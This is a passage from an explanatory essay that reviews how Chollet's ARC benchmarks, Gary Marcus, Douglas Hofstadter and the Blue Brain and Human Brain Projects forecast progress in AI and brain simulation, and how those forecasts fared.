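For some years Chollet's forecast looked good. A program much like the one he had suggested won the first ARC competition in 2020, solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. GPT-3 solved none, and four years later GPT-4o solved only about 5%, although companies had enlarged their models enormously. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to its reasoning model o1, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

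Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had by then founded the ARC Prize, which runs the tests. It released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles, in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the third version would test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal, because the first two versions tested only reasoning about a fixed picture.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, without instructions. There are 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations and 55 for competitions, as *Schema* (2026) reports. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing for the first time:

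level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

A machine that needs 40 actions where people need 20 scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. The rule builds Chollet's idea of efficiency into the score, at least for experience gained during the game.

| Test | Released | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 75.7% (December 2024), 98% (early 2026) |
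| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | a few percent | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 30.2% (July 2026), 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The 2026 results for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come from Google's Gemini models. People who took ARC-AGI-2 averaged about 60%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which limited the entries' computing power, scored 24%.

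Costs also fell. ARC Prize first estimated that o3 cost about $20 a puzzle when it scored 75.7%, though it later raised that estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives a cost of $0.52 a puzzle for Gemini's 98% score. Prices still vary widely, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differs by a factor of more than a thousand.

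GPT-6 Astra has two scores for ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that passes it the state of the game and determines what it can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000 (roughly $470 a game), and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000 (roughly $340 a game).

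Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

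The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike, but the Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. TNW warned about a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

### What the falling tests show

Chollet's claim that innate knowledge is required has failed as far as ARC can test it. OpenAI and Google don't publish their full designs, but there is no sign that they hard-coded Spelke's principles, and the 2020 winner, which used hand-written operations, never came close to these scores. The claim was still in circulation in March 2026, when *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited neural models' "persistent difficulty" with ARC as something its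 theory predicted, although Gemini had already scored 98% on the first version of the test.

The ingredients themselves may still matter. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. This resembles the model-building Lake and colleagues described and the small programming language Chollet recommended, but Astra developed it in training, a possibility Lake and colleagues had left open.

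The scores are less impressive than they look, partly because OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of ARC's 400 public training puzzles, and competitors had trained networks on hundreds of thousands of computer-generated ones. Chollet had tried to prevent this kind of practice by writing the puzzles by hand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. If so, the low scores of earlier years were equally poor evidence about general intelligence.

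ARC's designers also look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so AI scores at release are guaranteed to be low and are little help in predicting how long they will stay low. The time from release to a near-human score fell from five years to about one year and then to six months.

The claim that machines need far more data than people has held up better, but it now needs more careful wording. Astra learns new games quickly, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. Before it plays, however, a language model has read at least ten thousand times as many words as a person encounters. Chollet's formula for intelligence divides by prior knowledge and experience together, so a system with that much pretraining scores low even if it solves every puzzle, whether the pretraining counts as evolution or as schooling. His 2019 rules would have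 excluded language models, since he wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes.

### Where the forecasters stand now

Chollet changed his mind about some of this. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing everyone to language models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). After o3's result that December, he called the model a genuine breakthrough. He also wrote that AGI will have arrived when we can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He now runs Ndea, a company that combines neural networks with program search. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

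Lake has moved further towards neural networks and no longer treats the ability to combine ideas as evidence that the mind uses symbols. Tenenbaum still argues for explicit models of the world and of other people, now mainly as a way to build machines that work well with humans. Ullman tested language models on intuitive psychology in 2023. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone would be misled by the label on a closed bag, but it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the person could see inside.

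Zador has broadened his case into a call for "NeuroAI", meaning AI that takes ideas from neuroscience. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), whose 27 authors include the neural-network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to move and act as well as a real one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants hypothesised that general intelligence requires a body. In it, the neurobiologist Michael Stryker wrote that a real AI needs a model of the world that includes object persistence, quantity, space and causality, and that language models have no such model. Astra's rules for unfamiliar games are evidence against his claim about language models.

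In his own statement in that report, Zador says that brains run on 20 watts, that animals move more skilfully than robots, and that children learn language and concepts from a few examples while language models need "essentially the entire Internet". He doesn't repeat the claim that only a brain-like machine can be generally intelligent.

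## The public forecasts of Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter

Lake, Zador and Chollet made a few claims about machines and later dropped or softened some of them. Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter have made such claims publicly for decades, in books, magazine essays and offers to bet. Marcus is a psychologist who took his doctorate under Steven Pinker, taught at New York University, and built an AI company and sold it to Uber. Hofstadter is a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize, he asked how a self could arise from lifeless parts. Both thought that neural networks lacked something essential. Marcus still thinks so, but Hofstadter said in 2023 that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

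### Copying a string of digits

Marcus's forecasts start from a very simple task, which he described in 1998 and again in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A learner sees strings of binary digits, each paired with a copy of itself, and then has to complete a new pair:

```
1010 → 1010
0100 → 0100
1110 → 1110
1111 → ?
```

People answer 1111, because they conclude that the output is whatever the input is. In algebra this is y = x, where x is a variable that can stand for anything. In Marcus's experiments, networks that had trained only on strings ending in 0 put a 0 at the end of new strings too. The reason lies in how they learn:

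1. The network has one output unit for each digit.
2. Training adjusts the connections into an output unit according to that unit's own errors.
3. The last digit was always 0 in training, so its unit learned to stay off whatever the input.
4. The other units did learn to copy their digits, but nothing carries that lesson over to the last one.

Marcus concluded that networks which don't operate on variables will generalise well within the range of their training examples and badly outside it. His argument is related to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity, but it leads to a clearer prediction about machines, because he specified where they would fail. The SCAN networks that could not follow "jump twice" behaved as he expected. The prediction is harder to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody can say exactly what lies outside its training range.

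### Hitting a wall

In January 2018 Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten problems with the neural networks of the day. These included the need for huge amounts of data, trouble with tasks that differ slightly from the training examples, and answers that people could not fully trust. He wrote that other techniques would have to supplement deep learning to reach AGI, but he gave no date.

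In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," an essay published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, Marcus argued that the scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and training, were observations that might stop holding. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 in March 2023. In *Review of past predictions*, written at the start of 2025, Marcus nevertheless counted his warning about scaling as apparently confirmed, because many people in the industry had said in late 2024 that pure scaling was running out.

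Marcus has a point about enlarging networks and their training text, since companies did turn to other kinds of training around that time, such as the reinforcement learning that produced o1. But progress continued, and the tasks that the best models can finish have grown since GPT-4 from a few minutes of human work to about a week. The forecast has held up fairly well if the wall meant that larger networks and more text would not be enough, but it was wrong if the wall meant that systems built on deep learning would stop improving much. Marcus had not named a result that would distinguish the two readings.

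### Prompts that later models passed

Marcus also collected mistakes made by language models. In January 2020 he published examples from GPT-2. In one, the speaker has left clothes at the dry cleaner's, hasn't yet picked them up, and asks where they are. GPT-2 answered that they were at the speaker's mother's house. In August 2020 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published examples from GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person with a cold has accidentally added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

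Marcus and Davis said that these questions were not a representative sample. They had designed them to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and left out the ones it answered sensibly. Their examples could therefore show that GPT-3 made such mistakes, but not how often.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the questions on newer models and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Of the six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, a later version got four clearly right. Alexander expected similar improvement from image generators, which at the time often confused who was holding what. A reader called Vitor replied that this failure was fundamental, because the programs had no internal model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 a program would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as a fox wearing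 lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. Alexander claimed victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers objected to the pictures, and claimed victory again in July 2025 with images from ChatGPT.

Marcus replied to the first post in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, which Alexander quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Marcus granted that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he thought they still had no genuine comprehension and that he and Davis could therefore easily break them. He offered to bet that, within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in its reasoning about objects, time and causes. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find many such failures.

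Alexander predicted that particular errors would disappear, and Marcus predicted that new errors of the same kind would turn up. Both were right. The two predictions are about equally well supported, but Marcus's is less useful. A company that wants to know whether a model can answer customers' letters needs to know how often it will make mistakes, and it can't work that out from the fact that experts can still trick the model. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus also complained that Alexander had attributed to him the claim that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI to be a dead end. He had not claimed proof, but forecasters who don't claim proof should give a probability or a rate.

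### The yearly lists

Since 2022 Marcus has published forecasts for the year ahead and scored them himself, which few people in this field do. He judged all seven of his main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money". For 2025 he made 25 predictions and sorted them by confidence. He counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, published in December 2025. The table samples predictions from different years, including some that he has marked as misses.

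| Forecast | Made | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will not appear in 2024, or will disappoint | 2024 | It appeared in August 2025 | Held |
| Invented facts and reasoning errors will continue through 2025 | January 2025 | They did | Held |
| Driverless cars will stay in a modest number of cities in 2025 | January 2025 | They did | Held |
| AI will replace few if any radiologists in 2025 | January 2025 | Demand for them stayed high | Held |
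| There will be no AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | None appeared | Held |
| Generative AI may play a part in a large cyberattack in 2025 (low confidence) | January 2025 | Anthropic reported one that November | Held |
| People will see 2024 as the year of disillusionment with AI | Before 2024 | Many stayed enthusiastic | Mostly failed |
| OpenAI may not get another big funding round | Before late 2024 | It raised money at over $150 billion | Failed |
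| Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025 (medium confidence) | January 2025 | OpenAI's roughly tripled | Failed |
| 2025 will turn out to be the peak of the AI bubble | December 2025 | Valuations kept rising in 2026 | Unresolved, but doing badly |
| There will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | December 2025 | | Unresolved |

Marcus was completely wrong about investors, as he said himself. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. His forecasts of what the technology would do within a year were much better, and far more accurate than that of Elon Musk, who in April 2024 guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that, and he wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor had raised the stake to $10 million. Wadhwa and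 Marcus (2022) had already challenged another of Musk's statements about AGI in a *Fortune* article, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk accepted neither offer.

The lists support Marcus's theory of the mind less than the scores suggest. Six of the 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 concern profits, regulation, product announcements, lawsuits and electricity, and someone with no theory of cognition could have made them. Several others say that a flaw will persist, which is weak evidence for the theory if the opposite was implausible. For example, "hallucinations will continue" would have been wrong only if models had stopped inventing facts altogether, which almost nobody expected within a year.

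Marcus's forecast about driverless cars is more closely connected to the theory. In 2016 he suggested that outliers, rare situations absent from a system's training, would be a serious problem for these cars, much as unfamiliar inputs are in the digit-copying problem. Many people in the industry were then promising driverless cars within a few years, but nearly a decade later driverless service was still limited to a modest number of cities.

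### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus's most specific forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks on 30 December 2024:

- four that they would expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, and learning almost any new video game within hours;
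- two at the level of experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language;
- four at the limit of human ability: a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay, a Nobel-caliber discovery, and converting mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

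Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Those odds make sense only for someone who puts the chance of success above about 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). A panel acceptable to both men will judge the result and may allow up to about $1 million of computing per task. They left out physical work, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on robots.

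Even if AI can do the seven tasks that don't involve prize-winning work, Brundage needs one of the other three, and judges can easily disagree about what is Pulitzer-caliber. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). But on related questions, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and 90% that it would convert arbitrary proofs. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the video-game task is within reach, although those games are much smaller than commercial ones.

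The bet can show that Marcus was wrong about the date, but hardly that he was wrong about variables, because the rules let a system combine a neural network with anything else. In 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3, which can write and run computer code, had vindicated "neurosymbolic" AI, his preferred mixture of networks and symbols. He may be right, since programs do operate on variables, but he can then attribute any success to added symbols and any failure to their absence.

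### Marcus's position in 2026

Marcus's view has changed little. In a talk at the Royal Society in London, reported by R&D World, he said that language models rely on one thing the mind does, predicting sequences, whereas the mind has many parts that work in different ways. He doubts that AGI is the right goal at present and prefers specialised hybrids such as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. He also quoted a message in which Richard Sutton, who wrote the "bitter lesson", praised him as the first to argue that language models are limited. Sutton objects to language models for a different reason. He wants machines that learn from their own experience, and has not joined Marcus in asking for built-in symbols. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

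Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which Alexander published in 2026, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new idea as important as the Transformer, and asks how long that would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a years will probably last about as long again. This formula gives his numbers:

P(the wait exceeds t years) = a ÷ (a + t)

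The Transformer is nine years old, so a = 9 and there is an even chance that the next such idea arrives within nine years. For t = 3, the formula gives a 9 ÷ 12 = 75% chance that it takes more than three years, and so a 25% chance that it arrives sooner. If AGI needs an idea as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance that it arrives within about five years.

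The rule uses no information about minds or machines, and its answer depends on which past discovery one picks and on the assumption that one new idea will be enough. Still, Alexander is right that "something is missing" doesn't imply "a long time". A psychologist may be able to identify what a system lacks, but psychology offers little help in predicting how quickly thousands of engineers will find it.

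### Hofstadter on chess and translation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter wrote that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and would not be limited to chess. It might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step back from a task and examine it, and that nobody could limit a program with this ability to chess.

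Marcus's co-author Davis reviewed the book again in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* in 1996, after Garry Kasparov had won a first match against IBM's Deep Blue. He judged that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's forecast, since Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone and could not have said what checkmate is. He also called Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back and finding the machine's weaknesses. Davis added that this would remain true even if a later program won, as Deep Blue did the next year. That may be so, but then the result Hofstadter had said would not happen cannot count against his idea.

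"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told a reporter in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He instead named music and literature as beyond computers, saying they require a soul.

In January 2018, Hofstadter wrote in the *Atlantic* about testing Google Translate on a remark about a couple whose house has everything in pairs, including "his car and her car" (reproduced in New Savanna's *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation*, 2018). French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so a word-for-word translation gives "sa voiture et sa voiture" and loses the contrast between his car and hers. A human translator understands that the remark is about a couple and adds "à lui" and "à elle". Hofstadter explained that he translates ideas, not words, and lets them set off related ideas in his mind before he writes anything in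 the other language (quoted in Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*). Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* remarked that he was criticising the program for not being as good as he is.

Hofstadter concluded that machines would translate jokes, novels and poems well only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people, and that this was still extremely far off. In 2022 he wrote that neural networks translated complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second.

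### GPT-3 and the English Channel

In June 2022 Marcus, Davis, Pinker, Hofstadter, Alexander and Scott Aaronson argued by email about whether larger language models would be able to do all human intellectual work. According to Aaronson, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and the other four were more impressed by its blunders.

Hofstadter described GPT-3's blunders in the *Economist*, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also answered that a violin would break into four parts if someone dropped a jelly bean on it. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind them.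 He thought conscious machines were at least decades away, but added that his record at predicting the future was unimpressive and asked readers not to hold him to this forecast.

GPT-3 continues a text plausibly, and a list of questions usually has answers, so it tends to answer nonsense questions too. When users told it to reply "yo be real" to nonsense, it caught many absurd questions. Commenters on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed this test. One showed that GPT-3 sometimes also said "yo be real" when asked for the names of Warren Harding's great-grandparents, so it was confusing nonsense with questions it couldn't answer. Another objected that the instruction makes the test much easier. Suppose GPT-3 normally gives each question a one in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and a one in three chance after the warning. Without the warning, it needs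 evidence about 40,000 times as likely to come from a nonsense question as from a sensible one to become 80% sure that a question is nonsense. With the warning, the evidence only has to be eight times as likely.

That objection is a good one, but ChatGPT settled the practical question. It came out less than six months after Hofstadter's article and, according to a commenter, handled his questions without being given any warning. His question about the Channel was not absurd anyway, since an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.

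### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter explained his new view to Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast interview. He had once thought it would take hundreds of years to build anything remotely like a human mind. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, and later programs could translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He said his "whole intellectual edifice" was collapsing, which terrified him. Part of him thought machines would surpass people in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

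Hofstadter also gave a reason from his own theory, which holds that a system's symbols have meaning if they match the world consistently over a long time. In the 1960s he had written a program that put random words into grammatical patterns, and he thought its words meant nothing because they did not keep track of anything in the world. ChatGPT still made mistakes, such as claiming to prove that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (when n is 1, the number is 4). But most of its writing did match the world, so he felt obliged to say that there was meaning in it, and therefore ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. Bender and Koller would reject this argument, because they think meaning needs a link to the world that text can't supply.

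Hofstadter was especially surprised that a Transformer passes its signals in only one direction, because he had built his account of the self on loops. Readers of a transcript, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), pointed out that a language model does have a kind of loop, since each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. The post also notes that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so his fear of AI predated his public change of mind.

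Hofstadter remains critical of large language models. In July 2023 he attacked, in the *Atlantic*, an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice about why he wrote his book. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he called it a travesty, and Mill (2023), in *Hofstadter on LLMs*, quotes him calling such models "repellent and threatening to humanity". Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* reprints a later letter from Hofstadter to someone who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. He wrote that he found nothing in the chatbot's text that resembled genuine thinking. The letter is about particular passages, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told Kim. In his most recent essay, *Why Learning a Language Still Matters*, Hofstadter (2026) grants that AI can help anyone read and write in almost any language, but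 says he would still refuse an injection that made his Chinese perfect. He makes no forecast in it.

### Saying in advance what would count against the theory

Hofstadter changed his mind partly because he had specified what he did not expect to see, including a chess champion that could do nothing else and a good machine translation of an idiomatic passage. After chess, he could choose another task that machines couldn't do, but he had fewer examples left each time, and few by 2023. His current guess is five to twenty years, or no idea, and he hasn't specified any similar results that would show it was wrong.

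To his credit, Marcus has named specific tasks in his bets, but the bets test whether AGI will arrive by a certain date. He has supported his claim that networks need variables with examples of failure, but has not said what result would make him give it up. He could have predicted, for instance, how often a network without a code interpreter would still fail at copying or counting beyond its training range in a given year. McCoy and colleagues came close to this when they predicted that models would do worse on improbable text, and their prediction also held for a much better model.

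## The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Unlike Marcus and Hofstadter, who made forecasts about machines that other people were building, the neuroscientist Henry Markram made one about his own field. He gave a date by which he expected to build a whole-brain simulation, a computer model that reproduces the activity of a brain neuron by neuron. Markram was an established experimenter, best known for showing in the 1990s that a connection between two neurons grows stronger or weaker depending on which fires first. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project with IBM at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) to reconstruct a mammal's brain from laboratory data.

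### The ten-year forecast

In July 2009, Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford, "It is not impossible to build a human brain ..." He added that if he succeeded, a hologram would come to TED and give a talk. The BBC took him to mean a detailed, functional brain that would help scientists find treatments for mental illness.

By Markram's own standards, a program with the right number of very simple neurons would not fulfil his forecast. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, with about a billion neurons. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts that Markram wrote to IBM's chief technical officer and called the work a "hoax" and a "scam". Modha's neurons were single points that added up their inputs, whereas Markram wanted neurons with branches and realistic electrical behavior.

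In 2012 Markram and his partners proposed the Human Brain Project to the European Commission. That year, in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, he wrote that the goal was a complete simulation of the human brain, which he compared to a flight simulator. The proposal was more cautious. Its aim, as the Human Brain Project later summarised it, was to "lay the technical foundation for a new model of ICT-based brain research" (ICT means information technology) and to speed up work on brain disease and brain-like computers. The planners also hoped for smarter machines, and Popular Science's *The Countdown to Android Brains is Underway* notes that one of their six research areas joined brain models to robots.

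The Commission chose the project in January 2013. EPFL's *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding* describes a ten-year project, from 2013 to 2023, in which more than 80 institutions would reconstruct the brain "piece by piece" in supercomputers at an estimated cost of €1.19 billion. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the grant's first phase committed the partners to building six computing platforms, for purposes such as simulation, medical data and brain-inspired chips. The partners could therefore meet their obligations without simulating a human brain, but Markram's statement in Oxford would still be wrong if nobody had simulated one by 2019.

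### How Blue Brain built a piece of cortex

The Blue Brain team published its main result in October 2015. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, reconstructed a block of the cortex that handles touch from a rat's hind leg. They worked as follows:

1. **Recording.** They touched glass electrodes to more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain from two-week-old rats and filled the cells with dye. In 2,052 of them the dye showed the branches clearly enough to sort the cells into 55 types by shape.
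2. **Shapes.** They traced 1,009 of these neurons in three dimensions. Slicing a brain cuts off branches, so a program regrew the missing parts and then made extra copies with slightly different angles and lengths.
3. **Electrical types.** They injected current into more than 3,900 neurons. Some fired steadily, some in bursts and some in an irregular stutter. Combining 11 such patterns with the shapes gave 207 types.
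4. **Ion-channel equations.** The program divides each neuron into short segments. The membrane of each segment contains channels, tiny pores that let charged atoms through.
5. **Positions.** The team counted about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in real tissue and placed about 31,000 model neurons at that density in 0.29 cubic millimetres.
6. **Connections.** Nobody had mapped which neurons connect to which, so the program inferred it. It found about 638 million places where the output fibre of one neuron came close to a branch of another. Real fibres make far fewer contacts, so it deleted about 94% of these places, following rules based on measured tissue. That left about 37 million synapses, the contact points through which neurons signal, in 8 million connections.

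The equation for a channel goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked it out for the giant nerve fibre of the squid in 1952:

I = g × p × (V − E)

I is the current through all channels of one kind, g is how well they would conduct if they were all open, p is the fraction open, V is the voltage across the membrane and E is the voltage at which the flow stops. If g is 10 nanosiemens, a fifth of the channels are open, V is −50 millivolts and E is −85, the current is 10 × 0.2 × 35 = 70 picoamperes. That current changes the voltage, the voltage changes p, and the computer recalculates both for every segment, thousands of times for each second of simulated brain activity. A search procedure adjusts the values of g until the model neuron fires like the recorded ones.

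Markram and colleagues then compared the block with experiments they had not used to build it. In the simulation, as in living animals, some neurons fired in step with the surrounding population and others fired independently. Raising the calcium level shifted the block from scattered firing to synchronised waves, and new experiments on slices confirmed this. The model also exposed an error in published neuron counts, which were too low to account for the known number of synapses. The team counted again and got a higher figure.

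A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 2.8 million times as many as the block's 31,000. The ratio for synapses is almost the same, at roughly 100 trillion to 37 million. To get from the block to a human brain by July 2019, Markram would have had to double the size of the simulation about 21 times in 45 months, or roughly once every two months. The block also lacked blood vessels, the support cells called glia, the chemicals that adjust whole regions of the brain, and plasticity, the changes in connections by which animals learn.

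Progress before 2015 gave no reason to expect such speed. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes an earlier detailed model of 3,560 neurons, which Roger Traub and colleagues published in 2005. Detailed models had grown about ninefold in ten years. At that rate, a human-sized model would arrive in the 2080s. This estimate is crude because it uses only two data points, but making it requires no knowledge of neurons.

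### The objections and the open letter

Many neuroscientists had doubted the plan from the start. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported an uproar among them when the grant was announced. They had two main scientific objections.

The first was that the wiring data did not exist. In 2013 biologists had mapped the complete wiring of only one animal, the worm *C. elegans*. Markram answered that researchers did not need to measure everything. Horizon 2020 Projects' *Thinking of the future* describes the project's strategy as identifying the data that scientists must measure and predicting the rest. The 2015 block supports this strategy to some extent. A separate electron microscope study had found that neighbouring neurons in a mouse often share more synapses than their closeness would explain, and the block showed a similar pattern.

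But this kind of inference produces a typical piece of cortex. An animal's learned knowledge probably depends on which of its synapses are strong, and average statistics don't contain that information. The builders of Soar and ACT-R had the same trouble with learned content.

The second objection was that nobody had a theory of what the circuits do, so nobody could tell whether a large simulation was right. Engineers can check a flight simulator against the equations of aerodynamics and a real aircraft. A simulated brain produces billions of electrical pulses, and neuroscientists don't know which patterns of pulses amount to recognising a face. In a 2014 newspaper essay quoted by Picciano (2014), Gary Marcus wrote that the field needed a bridge between the languages of neuroscience and psychology, which comes along "maybe once in a generation". Markram hoped that simulation would help build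 this bridge, which is possible, but then he could not also use the bridge to check the simulation.

The dispute became public on 7 July 2014, when 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). By September more than 750 people had signed. In the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), they wrote that many laboratories had refused to join because the project's approach was too narrow, and that the latest plan narrowed it further by dropping a neuroscience subproject and 18 laboratories. They asked for an independent review. If the project failed the review, they wanted its funding, about €100 million a year, to go to grants for individual researchers, and they threatened to boycott the project's partner programmes.

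The signatories included Peter Dayan, a leading brain theorist at University College London, who told the *Guardian* that building the capacity for a larger simulation was "radically premature". Edvard and May-Britt Moser also signed, three months before they won a Nobel prize for discovering cells that help rats navigate. Zach Mainen, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project had no "realistic plan for understanding brain function".

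The project's leaders replied that they were saddened by a letter that divided the field, though The NESS (2014) quotes them as acknowledging "important concerns" and inviting the signatories to a scientific discussion. Robert Madelin, the Commission official responsible, wrote that he was "pretty confident" of resolving many of the concerns within a couple of months, but it took longer (Horizon 2020 Projects, *Madelin responds to Human Brain Project criticism*, 2014).

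### Mediation and new aims

In October 2014 the project's board appointed Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a large research centre in Jülich, Germany, to mediate. In March 2015 his group recommended a new form of governance and more cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behavior. The board dissolved the three-person executive committee that included Markram. The Human Brain Project (2015) told its funders that it had reduced the concentration of power and set aside 10% of its core budget for cognitive neuroscience.

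The aims changed as well. *HBP update BoF* (Ebell, 2016) lists a European research infrastructure of shared databases, software and computers as the first of six objectives, and simulating the brain as the third. Simulation had been the project's main selling point, but it was now one of several services.

AMICOR's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) reproduces the summary of a *Scientific American* investigation, in which critics faulted the project's management and unreasonable goals. The magazine also blamed the funders for putting politics ahead of science and supervising the project badly.

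### What the projects delivered

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. In Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a panel working for the Commission put the EU's contribution at €607 million. The panel counted more than 500 researchers, over 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. Among the results it praised were:

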